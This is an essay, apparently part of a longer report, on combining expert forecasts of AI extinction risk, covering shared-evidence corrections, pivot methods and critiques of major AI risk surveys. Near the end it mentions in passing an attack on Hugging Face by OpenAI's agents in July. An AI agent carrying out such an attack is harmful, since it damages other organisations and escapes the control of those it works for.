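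Learning the best way to combine the experts' answers takes far more data than estimating one average correlation. Lin and Chen (2023) prove in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* that the number of past questions required generally grows exponentially with the number of experts, because any subset of experts may share evidence in its own way. If each expert's evidence can take only two forms, each additional expert roughly doubles their lower bound on that number. The requirement stops growing with the panel when there is no dependence to correct, meaning that the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome.

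AI extinction questions have no scored outcomes, so an organiser can at best take a rough value of ρ from shorter-range questions, such as those about next year's benchmark scores.

### How a plain average treats shared evidence

Suppose nine experts estimate how many months a company will take to build a data centre. All nine read the same report, and each also spoke to a different contractor. The report and the contractors are equally reliable, and their errors are independent. The experts have no other information and at first considered every length of time equally plausible (a flat prior). Each expert's best estimate is then the average of the report's figure and their contractor's figure.

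We can set the error variance of each source to 1. In the average of the nine answers, the report has half the weight and the nine contractors share the other half, so the error variance is (1/2)² × 1 + (1/2)² × 1/9 = 0.278. Someone who had all ten figures would give each a weight of one tenth, and the error variance would be 0.1. The average of the nine answers is less accurate because it counts the report nine times, once in each expert's answer. In the earlier notation, ρ is 0.5 and the nine experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, although their combined evidence is worth five.

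Suppose the report's estimate is 8 months and the contractors' own figures average 16. The mean answer is 12 months, while the best estimate from all ten sources is (8 + 9 × 16)/10 = 15.2. An organiser who sees only the nine answers cannot calculate this best estimate, because the mean answer doesn't show how much of it comes from the report.

### Asking experts to predict the average

Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, propose also asking each expert to predict the other experts' average answer. These predictions help reveal the shared evidence, because it is the part of a colleague's information that an expert already knows.

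In the data centre example, let s be the report's figure, t one expert's private figure from a contractor, and T the average of all nine private figures.

1. The expert's own answer is (s + t)/2, so the mean answer is x = (s + T)/2.
2. To predict a colleague's answer, the expert has to guess what the colleague's contractor said. The best guess is the expert's own estimate, (s + t)/2. The predicted answer is the average of this guess and s, which is (3s + t)/4.
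3. The mean prediction is therefore m = (3s + T)/4, and subtracting it from the mean answer gives x − m = (T − s)/4.
4. The best estimate is (s + 9T)/10. It exceeds the mean answer by 0.4 × (T − s), which is 1.6 × (x − m).

The best estimate is therefore x + 1.6(x − m). With s = 8 and T = 16, the mean answer is 12 and the mean prediction is 10, so the best estimate is 12 + 1.6 × 2 = 15.2. The organiser can calculate this without seeing the report or hearing from any contractor.

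The factor of 1.6 is right only for this panel. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) gives the general factor for large panels as 1/(pw), where p is the share of experts with private evidence and w is the weight they give it. Here p is 1 and w is 1/2, so the factor would be 2 in a very large panel. It is smaller with nine experts because their private evidence is limited and the report is still worth using.

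An organiser rarely knows p or w, but neither can exceed 1, so the factor in a large panel is at least 1. Palley and Soll's cautious version, called the minimal pivot, uses a factor of 1, which gives 2x − m. Rilling's neutral pivot uses a factor of 2, which gives 3x − 2m. He proves that in large panels that fit the model, any factor between 0 and 2 does at least as well as the plain mean in expected squared error.

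| Estimate in the example | Months | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer, x | 12 | 0.278 |
| Minimal pivot, 2x − m | 14 | 0.125 |
| Best estimate, x + 1.6(x − m) | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Neutral pivot, 3x − 2m | 16 | 0.111 |

Rilling compared the methods on twelve datasets, and both pivots had smaller typical errors than the plain mean on all of them. The neutral pivot reduced the typical error by up to 30% when people estimated how often biased coins would land heads and the experimenters controlled who saw which tosses. For basketball tournaments, the closest task to forecasting world events, it reduced the error by 3% in one round and less than 1% in another. The method works best when people's evidence resembles the model, and nobody can check whether it does for a panel on AI risk.

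#### What can go wrong with the predictions

The method assumes that experts use their evidence sensibly when they predict each other's answers. If the nine experts all assume that their colleagues agree with them, the mean prediction equals the mean answer and the method corrects nothing. If they all predict 8 months because that is the report's figure, the formula gives 12 + 1.6 × 4 = 18.4 months, which is further from the report's figure than even the average contractor's answer.

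AI experts could easily make the second mistake. Many know the result of the last survey and may predict the same result for the next one. The difference between answers and predictions would then partly measure how opinion had changed since the last survey, and the formula would exaggerate the change.

Probabilities near zero cause another problem. In Palley and Soll's coin experiment, the minimal pivot tended to help most when the chance of heads was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%. If experts give extinction an average probability of 4% and, on average, predict that the other experts will average 10%, the minimal pivot gives −2%. Rilling replaces such results with the nearest possible value, here zero, but few people would conclude from a 4% average that extinction is impossible. Applying the same correction to log odds would give 1.5%, but he did not test that version.

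An expert can also manipulate the result. If one expert in a panel of nine deliberately understates their prediction of the average by 18 points, the mean prediction falls by 2 points and the neutral pivot rises by 4. Where people care about the headline result, the organiser should check whether a few odd predictions account for most of the correction.

#### Evidence that adds up

In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley (2016) worked out a separate correction for each of three patterns of shared evidence, because no single formula is best for all of them. In the data centre example, every source estimates the same quantity, but sometimes each expert knows about a different part of a total.

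*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) studies totals whose parts are known to different experts. Suppose nine experts estimate next year's losses from AI accidents, measured as the difference from a normal year. All nine know one common part of the total, each also knows one part that nobody else has seen, and they expect the parts they don't know to be zero on average. An expert asked to predict a colleague's answer will then give the common part, so one such prediction is enough to reveal it.

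If the mean answer is 12 and the prediction is 10, the nine private parts average 2 and add up to 18, so the best estimate of the total is 10 + 18 = 28. The same mean answer and prediction gave 15.2 in the data centre example, so the organiser must know how the pieces of evidence combine before choosing a formula.

For totals, the plain average correctly counts the common part once, but it counts only one ninth of each private part. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää (2017) therefore considers the usual explanation, that averages give shared evidence too much weight, not entirely accurate and puts more emphasis on the underuse of private evidence. Both descriptions are correct in the data centre example, where the report gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1 and each contractor gets 0.056 instead of 0.1.

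When evidence overlaps in more complicated ways, Frongillo and colleagues show that asking each expert one well-chosen question can still recover all the evidence. With fewer questions, the guaranteed accuracy falls in proportion. The questions may require long chains of reasoning about what one expert expects another to expect, and all the experts must know how everyone's evidence is related. The payments for honest answers also ultimately depend on the true outcome, which is unavailable in an extinction survey.

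### The surprisingly popular answer

For yes/no questions, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to vote and to predict how others will vote. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people voted against it.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In their simplified model of this question, 67% vote yes, and 95% would do so if Philadelphia were the capital. Voters know both percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so their predictions fall between the two. Yes voters expect 86% to vote yes, and no voters expect 71%. Both predictions are above the actual 67%, so yes is less popular than expected and the method gives the correct answer,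 no.

Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. Art professionals show how shared evidence can mislead a majority. They all know that most works sell for less than $30,000, and each uses this fact to judge unfamiliar works. The average professional recognises that a $100,000 work is worth more than $30,000 in 30% of cases, but a majority of the panel does so in only 10%. The method in effect lowers the share of votes required for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

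Prelec and colleagues point out that the method can be used on questions whose answers nobody can verify, which makes it attractive for AI risk. But it depends on people knowing roughly how the votes would split if each answer were true. Americans, for example, have some idea how many people would recognise a real state capital. AI experts have never seen how their colleagues vote in a world that is heading for extinction, so their predictions of the vote are more likely to reflect past surveys.

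The method also selects an answer but doesn't give a probability. If a typical panel were asked whether extinction is more likely than not, most experts would say no, and "no" might also be the surprisingly popular answer. The organiser would still not know whether the evidence supported 1% or 30%. Asking whether current evidence supports a probability above 10% would be more informative, but experts would then have to predict their colleagues' votes on an even more abstract question.

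### Moving an average away from 50%

Separate evidence can justify a combined probability more extreme than any expert's answer, as Kahn's formula showed. In Satopää's example, two doctors each put the chance that a patient is healthy at 90%, one based on a scan and the other on a blood test. Any ordinary average of their answers is still 90%.

A common correction pushes the average away from 50%, for example by squaring the odds. An average of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or 94%. An average of 10% becomes 1.2%. How far to push depends on how much private evidence the experts have. If they all relied on the same report, the organiser shouldn't push at all.

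The direction of the adjustment also depends on what the experts would have believed without their evidence. In Satopää's framework, a good combination moves the average further from that starting point, which need not be 50%. Suppose two AI experts would have given extinction a probability of 1%, and each found separate evidence that raised it to 10%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 11, so counting both multiplies them by 121 and gives 55%. Someone who assumed that the experts had started at 50% would have lowered the 10% average to 1.2%.

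The starting point matters more in larger panels. If ten experts with independent evidence all answer 20% after starting at 50%, the formula that Lin and Chen use for independent experts gives a probability of about one in a million. If they started at 10%, the formula gives 99.7%. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, prove more generally that when many experts have independent evidence and the organiser doesn't know their starting point, no rule based on their answers alone can guarantee much better results than always answering 50%.

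If enough questions had known answers, an organiser could try several corrections and keep the most accurate. Corrections can't be tested this way on extinction questions, and experts disagree about the starting point. An organiser who pushed a low average towards zero would therefore be presenting an assumption as a finding of the survey.

### Giving less weight to clusters

If several experts rely on the same sources, the organiser can treat them as a cluster and give each of them less weight. Suppose ten experts are equally accurate, but eight belong to one research group and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The other two experts' errors are independent of each other and of the group's. The group's average is then only slightly more reliable than one expert. The most accurate combination gives the whole group a weight of 38% and each outsider 31%, and its error variance is 43% lower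 than if all ten experts had equal weight.

If the group averages 10% and the two outsiders average 40%, equal weights give 16% and the new weights give 29%. Such a large change needs good evidence that the cluster is real, because if all ten experts' errors were independent, the new weights would more than double the error variance. The organiser should define the clusters from employers, co-authors and the experts' answers about what they have read before looking at anyone's probabilities. An organiser who has already seen the probabilities can easily find a grouping that produces a preferred result.

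Clusters are a simplified picture of who reads whom. Fernandes (2026), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, models the whole network. In his model, each expert averages their own forecast with those of the people they are connected to before answering the survey. As in Golub and Jackson's model, this makes the panel's average less accurate if everyone is connected only to one central expert, but not if everyone has the same number of connections. With a central expert and an initial error correlation of 0.2, the average's error variance rises by 41% in a panel of ten and by 91% in a panel of a hundred. With an initial correlation of 0.8, it rises by only 6% in a panel of a hundred, because the experts' errors were already so similar.

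Several central experts do less harm than one. If the hundred experts belong to four equal groups, each with its own central expert, Fernandes's formula gives an increase of about 20% instead of 91%.

An organiser who knew the network could often calculate the experts' original forecasts from the reported ones. Suppose a central expert reports 20% and three others report 25%, 25% and 30%. If each of the three averaged their own original forecast with the central expert's, and the central expert averaged all four, the original forecasts must have been 40% for the central expert and 10%, 10% and 20% for the others. The original mean was 20%, not the reported 25%. But as with a single deferring expert, the result depends on how much weight each expert gave each forecast, which experts seldom know. A map of the network is therefore more useful for choosing a panel with several centres than for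 recovering its members' original forecasts.

### Reporting results under several values of ρ

For a question about AI extinction, the uncorrected average of the experts' own sealed views is the safest headline figure, because it depends on the fewest hidden choices and nobody can show that a particular correction improves it. It is not necessarily the most accurate figure. An organiser who has also asked experts to predict the average can publish the minimal and neutral pivots beside it, along with a version that gives clusters less weight. The organiser should announce all these calculations before opening the answers.

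The uncertainty around the headline figure should allow for correlated errors. If the answers of n experts have a standard deviation of S, the standard error of their mean for an assumed ρ is:

standard error = S × √(1/n + ρ/(1−ρ))

This follows from the earlier formula for the average's error, because the visible spread contains only the personal part of each expert's error. When probabilities are small, calculating in log odds is better because it keeps the range from going below zero. In the table, the log odds of 100 experts have an average equivalent to a probability of 10% and a standard deviation of 1.5. Each range extends one standard error on either side of the average.

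| Assumed ρ | Effective number of experts | Range around 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.7% to 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 6.2% to 15.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.0% to 23% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7% to 41% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5% to 69% |

Every row uses the same answers and changes only the assumed ρ. An expert's error here means the distance between their answer and the probability that the full evidence would support, since no outcome can provide a better standard. The ranges also assume that shared errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If the whole field has a lasting bias, the true figure may lie outside all the ranges.

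A published result could give the panel's average as 10%, with a range of 6% to 16% if ρ is 0.1 and 2% to 41% if it is 0.6. Readers can then see whether their decision depends on the value assumed for ρ. Someone who would support the same safety measures at 4% as at 23% doesn't need to know whether ρ is 0 or 0.3.

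## Judging the main AI risk surveys by how they collected answers

Most large surveys of AI risk keep respondents from seeing each other's answers until everyone has replied. However, none of the main surveys appears to have recorded which published probabilities respondents had already seen. None appears to have asked respondents separately for their own view and for their view after taking everything into account, including other experts' opinions, or to have shown other experts' probabilities to a random subset of respondents.

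### Surveys that researchers answer alone

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The third survey took place in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its results. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). One question asked for the probability that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

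The invitation linked to earlier surveys in the series. This was a weakness because AI Impacts asks almost the same questions each time, so a researcher who followed the links could look up the field's previous answers before responding. AI Impacts discusses the links only as a way for worried researchers to guess the topic, and replies that the linked documents do not foreground extinction. That reasonably addresses concerns about who takes part, but it doesn't show whether some respondents had the old median in mind. Moving the links to the end of the survey would be an easy way to remove this problem.

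AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or permanent severe disempowerment.

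The median answer to the extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% even when few respondents have changed their minds. The two medians may also come from different questions. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question, and one version had a median of 10%. In 2024, 1,489 of the 1,580 respondents answered the extinction question, so that year's median may combine several versions. The response rate also fell from 15% to about 10%, so a different mix of people may have replied.

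*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which a team at University College London ran between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 randomly selected researchers who had written AI preprints, and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey asked what one thing worried each researcher most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 10% for misuse. Respondents couldn't answer this question by repeating a well-known number, although public debate can still influence which worry comes to mind first.

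The 3% is compatible with the medians from AI Impacts, because a researcher can give extinction a probability of 5% and still worry most about misuse, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4%, and some readers would include those in existential risk.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to measuring exposure. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew several concepts from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term.

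Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't discuss existential risk. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. This randomised their exposure to arguments, but not to other experts' probability estimates. With about 28 people per text, two groups' average ratings could differ by 0.6 points on the five-point scale by chance. Comparing how much each person's rating changed would detect smaller effects.

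Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the respondents in Field's sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field also attended. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They rated the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks 1.57 out of 5 on average, while academics rated it 3.27. If the errors of seven people from one programme have a correlation of 0.5, their answers give less information than those of two independent experts would.

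Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey had 44 respondents, including some of Bensinger's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one reader ranked the survey's results about fourth highest among roughly 15 existing estimates. The reader had expected the average of 44 people to fall near the middle, but had correctly predicted that people from MIRI would give much higher probabilities than the rest.

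If the respondents had anchored on the typical published estimate, their average should have been near the middle. They may instead have anchored on the higher figures common in their own circle, or Bensinger may have reached unusually worried people. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, because nobody recorded the respondents' estimates before they joined that circle.

### Panels whose members compare answers

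In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk for subject experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests). Participants first made separate forecasts and then exchanged arguments for months. The superforecasters gave human extinction from AI a much lower probability than the AI experts did, and the exchange barely narrowed the gap.

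*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the tournament for a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. A single figure hides the disagreement that the tournament was meant to examine, so anyone who quotes it should say which group gave it and at what stage. The lasting gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters shows that experts can read each other's forecasts for months without herding across the two groups. It doesn't show that errors were independent within either group, because the AI experts may have relied on the same literature and the superforecasters may all have started from how rarely catastrophes happen.

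Saeri and colleagues, from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The 272 experts rated 24 AI risks and gave reasons, then saw their peers' responses and could revise their ratings. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments add no new safeguards. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures cannot be compared with estimates of extinction risk.

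The headline figures do not show how much the experts agreed before they saw each other's responses. Saeri and colleagues argue that repeated rounds help to distinguish stable consensus from premature convergence, but only a comparison of the rounds could show which occurred. They have put the study's data online. The first-round ratings matter most for judging independence and should be reported beside the final results.

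For dangerous AI capabilities, the most severe risk in the study, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval doesn't account for errors the experts share. If the panel had 100 experts, a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors would widen the interval to roughly 5% to 38%.

The study kept panellists' answers anonymous, but it lists many panellists as co-authors and names others in the acknowledgements. The rest chose to stay unnamed. Readers can therefore see which institutions the panel drew on, which is more than most surveys offer.

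FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts in waves. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, FRI asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public specific questions and measures their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026, it asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. FRI had already published results from the panel in 2025, so members could have read them even if the organisers did not send them out.

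| Survey | Fieldwork | Invitations and answers | Access to others' answers | Closest thing to a record of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, third survey | October 2023 | About 20,000 invited, 2,778 answered | Not to current answers, but the invitation linked to earlier surveys | Previous thought about the subject |
| AI Impacts, fourth survey | December 2024 | 1,580 answered, about a tenth of those invited | Probably as in 2023 | Probably as in 2023 |
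| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 99,516 invited, 4,260 analysed | No | How far the respondent's job involves AI |
| Field | Published in 2025 | 1,090 invited, 111 answered | No | Familiarity with safety concepts |
| Bensinger | 2021 | 44 answered | About 15 earlier estimates were public | Differences between organisations |
| FRI tournament | 2022 | Subject experts and superforecasters | Yes, after separate forecasts | The separate first forecasts |
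| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 826 traceable invitations, 163 completions, 272 experts in all | Yes, between rounds | First-round ratings and written reasons |
| LEAP | Late spring 2026 for the catastrophe question | Experts, forecasters and the public | Earlier results were public | Answers from earlier waves |

### Selective response

Influence is only one reason a survey's average may be too high or too low. Just 15% of recipients answered Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), and one reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened it.

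A rough calculation shows how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose only 30% of AI researchers think the probability of extinction is 5% or more. For half of the respondents to say so, these researchers would have to reply 2.3 times as often as the others (25% compared with 10.7%). The largest differences AI Impacts measured between demographic groups were smaller. Women, for example, replied at about two thirds of the overall rate.

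AI Impacts also gave unworried people few reasons to stay away. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents around $50 each. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction did not come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The organisers know of a few people who stayed away because of their opinions, and judging by an informal poll, this might explain about a tenth of refusals.

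Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. This is the survey's best evidence that worried specialists did not produce its headline median by replying in large numbers.

The same result is much less reassuring about whether public statements influenced the answers. People who barely remember thinking about a subject have little evidence of their own, so many may have repeated a figure they had heard or chosen a small round number. The median of 5% in both groups could mean that specialists and non-specialists reached the same conclusion separately, or that both had heard the same few public estimates. AI Impacts could learn more by asking respondents where their number came from. It already tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer,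 and recordings of those tests might show whether they mention Hinton or an earlier survey.

A response rate can also depend on what the organiser counts. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for their survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts the rate for the same survey at 4%, counting only the responses in the final analysis. Counting completed surveys would give 5.3%. AI Impacts reports 15% for its own survey, which is between two and three and a half times as high, depending on the count. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment, which may explain part of the difference.

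When respondents choose themselves, selection can outweigh every other influence on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people attending a Harvard event about AI risk, using a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their mean was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean, and their median was between 40% and 60%. The organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank box and asked more than two years later, so selection may not explain the whole difference. But copying published estimates near 10% could not plausibly have produced a mean of about 50%.

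### Wording and money

Some apparent disagreements between surveys come from differences in their questions. The clearest example is within the 2023 survey, where Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap shows how strongly the wording affected the answers.

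Answers to the extinction questions were more stable, with a median of 5% or 10% for each version. This supports the claim that researchers do not consider the risk negligible, but it does not show whether others influenced their answers, since a person who has borrowed a figure can repeat it in answer to differently worded questions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of 5% for an extremely bad long-run outcome and mentions another team's finding of 2% for a similar but not identical question.

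O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They think the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and reveals little about the diversity or uncertainty of their opinions. Their own open question revealed a range of worries that a probability question would miss. But a policymaker cannot learn from the answers whether researchers put the risk of extinction at one in a million or one in ten. A probability question also shows the diversity of opinion if the organiser publishes the full distribution of answers. A survey can include both questions, with the open one first.

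Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their study. Their scale puts a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the collapse of democratic norms on the same level, although these may not be equally bad. Some experts may have thought mainly of money, which is easy to count, and others of deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below 10%, so the count of 18 risks depends partly on where they set the thresholds.

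There is little direct evidence that funders have affected any of these results. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce selective response. It has also tried different logos and affiliations and found similar response rates. This suggests that the organisers' identity has little effect on who takes part, though it could still affect which questions the organisers ask.

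The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but according to Saeri and colleagues it did not influence the collection or analysis of the answers. The experts ranked finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. The panel's makeup is a simpler explanation for that ranking than the bank's involvement. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk specialists from financial services among the panellists, and people often know most about the dangers in their own industry. Publishing the finance ratings with and without those panellists would test this explanation.

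### What the spread of answers shows

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of a survey from December 2024, evidently the one by AI Impacts. A quarter of the researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. His conclusion that the field cannot agree on anything goes too far, since three quarters of the respondents gave a probability of at least 1%, which would be alarming for almost any other technology.

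The spread of answers does place some limit on herding. Suppose everyone had moved part of the way from their own view towards a well-known estimate of 10%. Even someone whose own view was 0% would end up above 1% if they moved more than a tenth of the way. The quarter of respondents who answered 1% or less can therefore have moved at most a tenth of the way.

This limit assumes that people adjust in percentage points. If they adjust in log odds instead, someone who started at about 0.09% could reach 1% by moving halfway to 10%. The spread therefore rules out strong, uniform deference only if researchers adjust in percentage points, and nobody knows whether they do.

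The quartiles also show which answers contribute most to the mean. If the mean is 18%, as Smartmania reports, the highest quarter of answers must average between 36% and 61%, depending on where the other answers fall within their quartiles. The roughly 370 people in that quarter account for at least half of the mean. If many of them share an employer or favour the same few authors, the mean depends heavily on one cluster. The median would hardly change if all of them answered 30% instead.

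Part of the spread may come from disagreement about politics rather than about AI. One of Hanania's readers suspects that some low estimates assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. Two experts who agree about AI could then answer 2% and 20% because they expect different regulation. A survey can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking for the probability with and without new regulation, much as Saeri and colleagues asked for ratings with and without new safeguards.

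Field also found that respondents' opinions cluster. Those who thought that people can simply switch off a misbehaving AI also tended to see future systems as tools without goals of their own and to consider catastrophic risks overstated. Those who expected AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation tended to take the risks more seriously. The clusters are loose, since Field linked any two beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25. Even so, they suggest that some of the variety among the 111 respondents comes from two broad outlooks, each with its own literature, rather than from independent assessments.

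The same uncertainty appears on questions that can eventually be scored. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the LEAP experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous maths problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

### Surveys before and after September 2026

All the surveys in the table collected their answers before the public warnings of September 2026. The fourth AI Impacts survey appeared that same month, but its respondents had answered 21 months earlier. Its median of 10% matches the figure that Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton discussed in public. The respondents were not echoing Hubinger, but they did not independently confirm his estimate either, since he and they could have drawn on the same older sources, including Hinton's earlier statements.

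Answers to the next survey may be less independent, because anyone who responds now may have read the September statements, the newly published median of 10%, or both. They may also have watched the interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research released after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Smartmania reports that one participant, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about a half, and that another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

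Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey taken after the September warnings, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October. Thirty per cent found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Without answers from the same people in August, nobody can tell whether the warnings raised these figures.

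Comparing the results with those of an older survey would be misleading. In October, 48.5% of the researchers expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity. In 2023, 68% of respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. The gap of almost 20 points arises because different respondents were asked different questions.

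An earlier burst of public concern provides a little evidence about whether publicity changes experts' answers. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and many experts signed the statement on extinction risk. The date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, but the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at about 5%. The publicity evidently did not raise the typical researcher's risk estimate much. The surveys could have missed smaller effects, because a median at a round number is slow to move and AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two.

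LEAP is better placed to measure the effect of the September warnings because it can ask the same members again. None of these surveys has yet published answers from the same experts before and after the warnings. Even if LEAP repeated its question from late spring, any change in the answers could also reflect the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Only an experiment can properly separate the influence of other people's estimates from the effect of events.

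### A test that an existing panel could run

FRI could run such an experiment in the next wave of LEAP. Members would first give their own sealed answers to the catastrophe question and then say which published estimates they remembered. A week later, the organisers would randomly divide 300 of them into three groups of 100. The first group would see the median and middle half of the sealed answers, the second would read a selection of members' reasons with every number removed, and the third would read a neutral text of the same length. Everyone would answer again and then see all the material.

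The median should come from the answers just collected because nobody could have seen it before, whereas members might have absorbed a well-known estimate years ago. Dividing members into groups after their first answer also prevents differences in who chooses to respond from creating a false difference between the groups, provided that few members drop out during the week.

The main result would be the share of the distance between their first answer and the median that members close. Someone who answers 30%, sees a median of 10% and moves to 26% has closed a fifth of it. The group with the neutral text shows how far answers drift towards the middle without any influence. If first answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and second answers vary by another 10 points for unrelated reasons, the difference in the share closed between two groups of 100 has a standard error of 0.07. If members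 give the median a weight of one fifth, the test would detect it about 80% of the time with groups of 100, but only about half the time with groups of 50, so a smaller panel should leave out the group that reads reasons.

AI Impacts could do even better, because it already assigns question versions at random and has far more respondents. After people have answered a question, it could show 150 of them the median of an earlier batch of answers, give another 150 a neutral text, and ask both groups the question again. The test would need about a fifth of a sample as large as the fourth survey's, and it would detect a weight of one fifth on the median more than 90% of the time. The main results could still use the sealed first answers.

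These experiments would measure how much experts follow each other, but not whether following makes their average less accurate. To test that, FRI would need to ask questions that can be scored, and show a random half of the members the panel's median on each one before they answer. If the average of the blind answers were closer to the truth on 60% of questions, as in the Estimize experiment, FRI would need about 200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. No panel could ask that many in one wave, but one that adds short-range questions every few months could reach 200 over several years.
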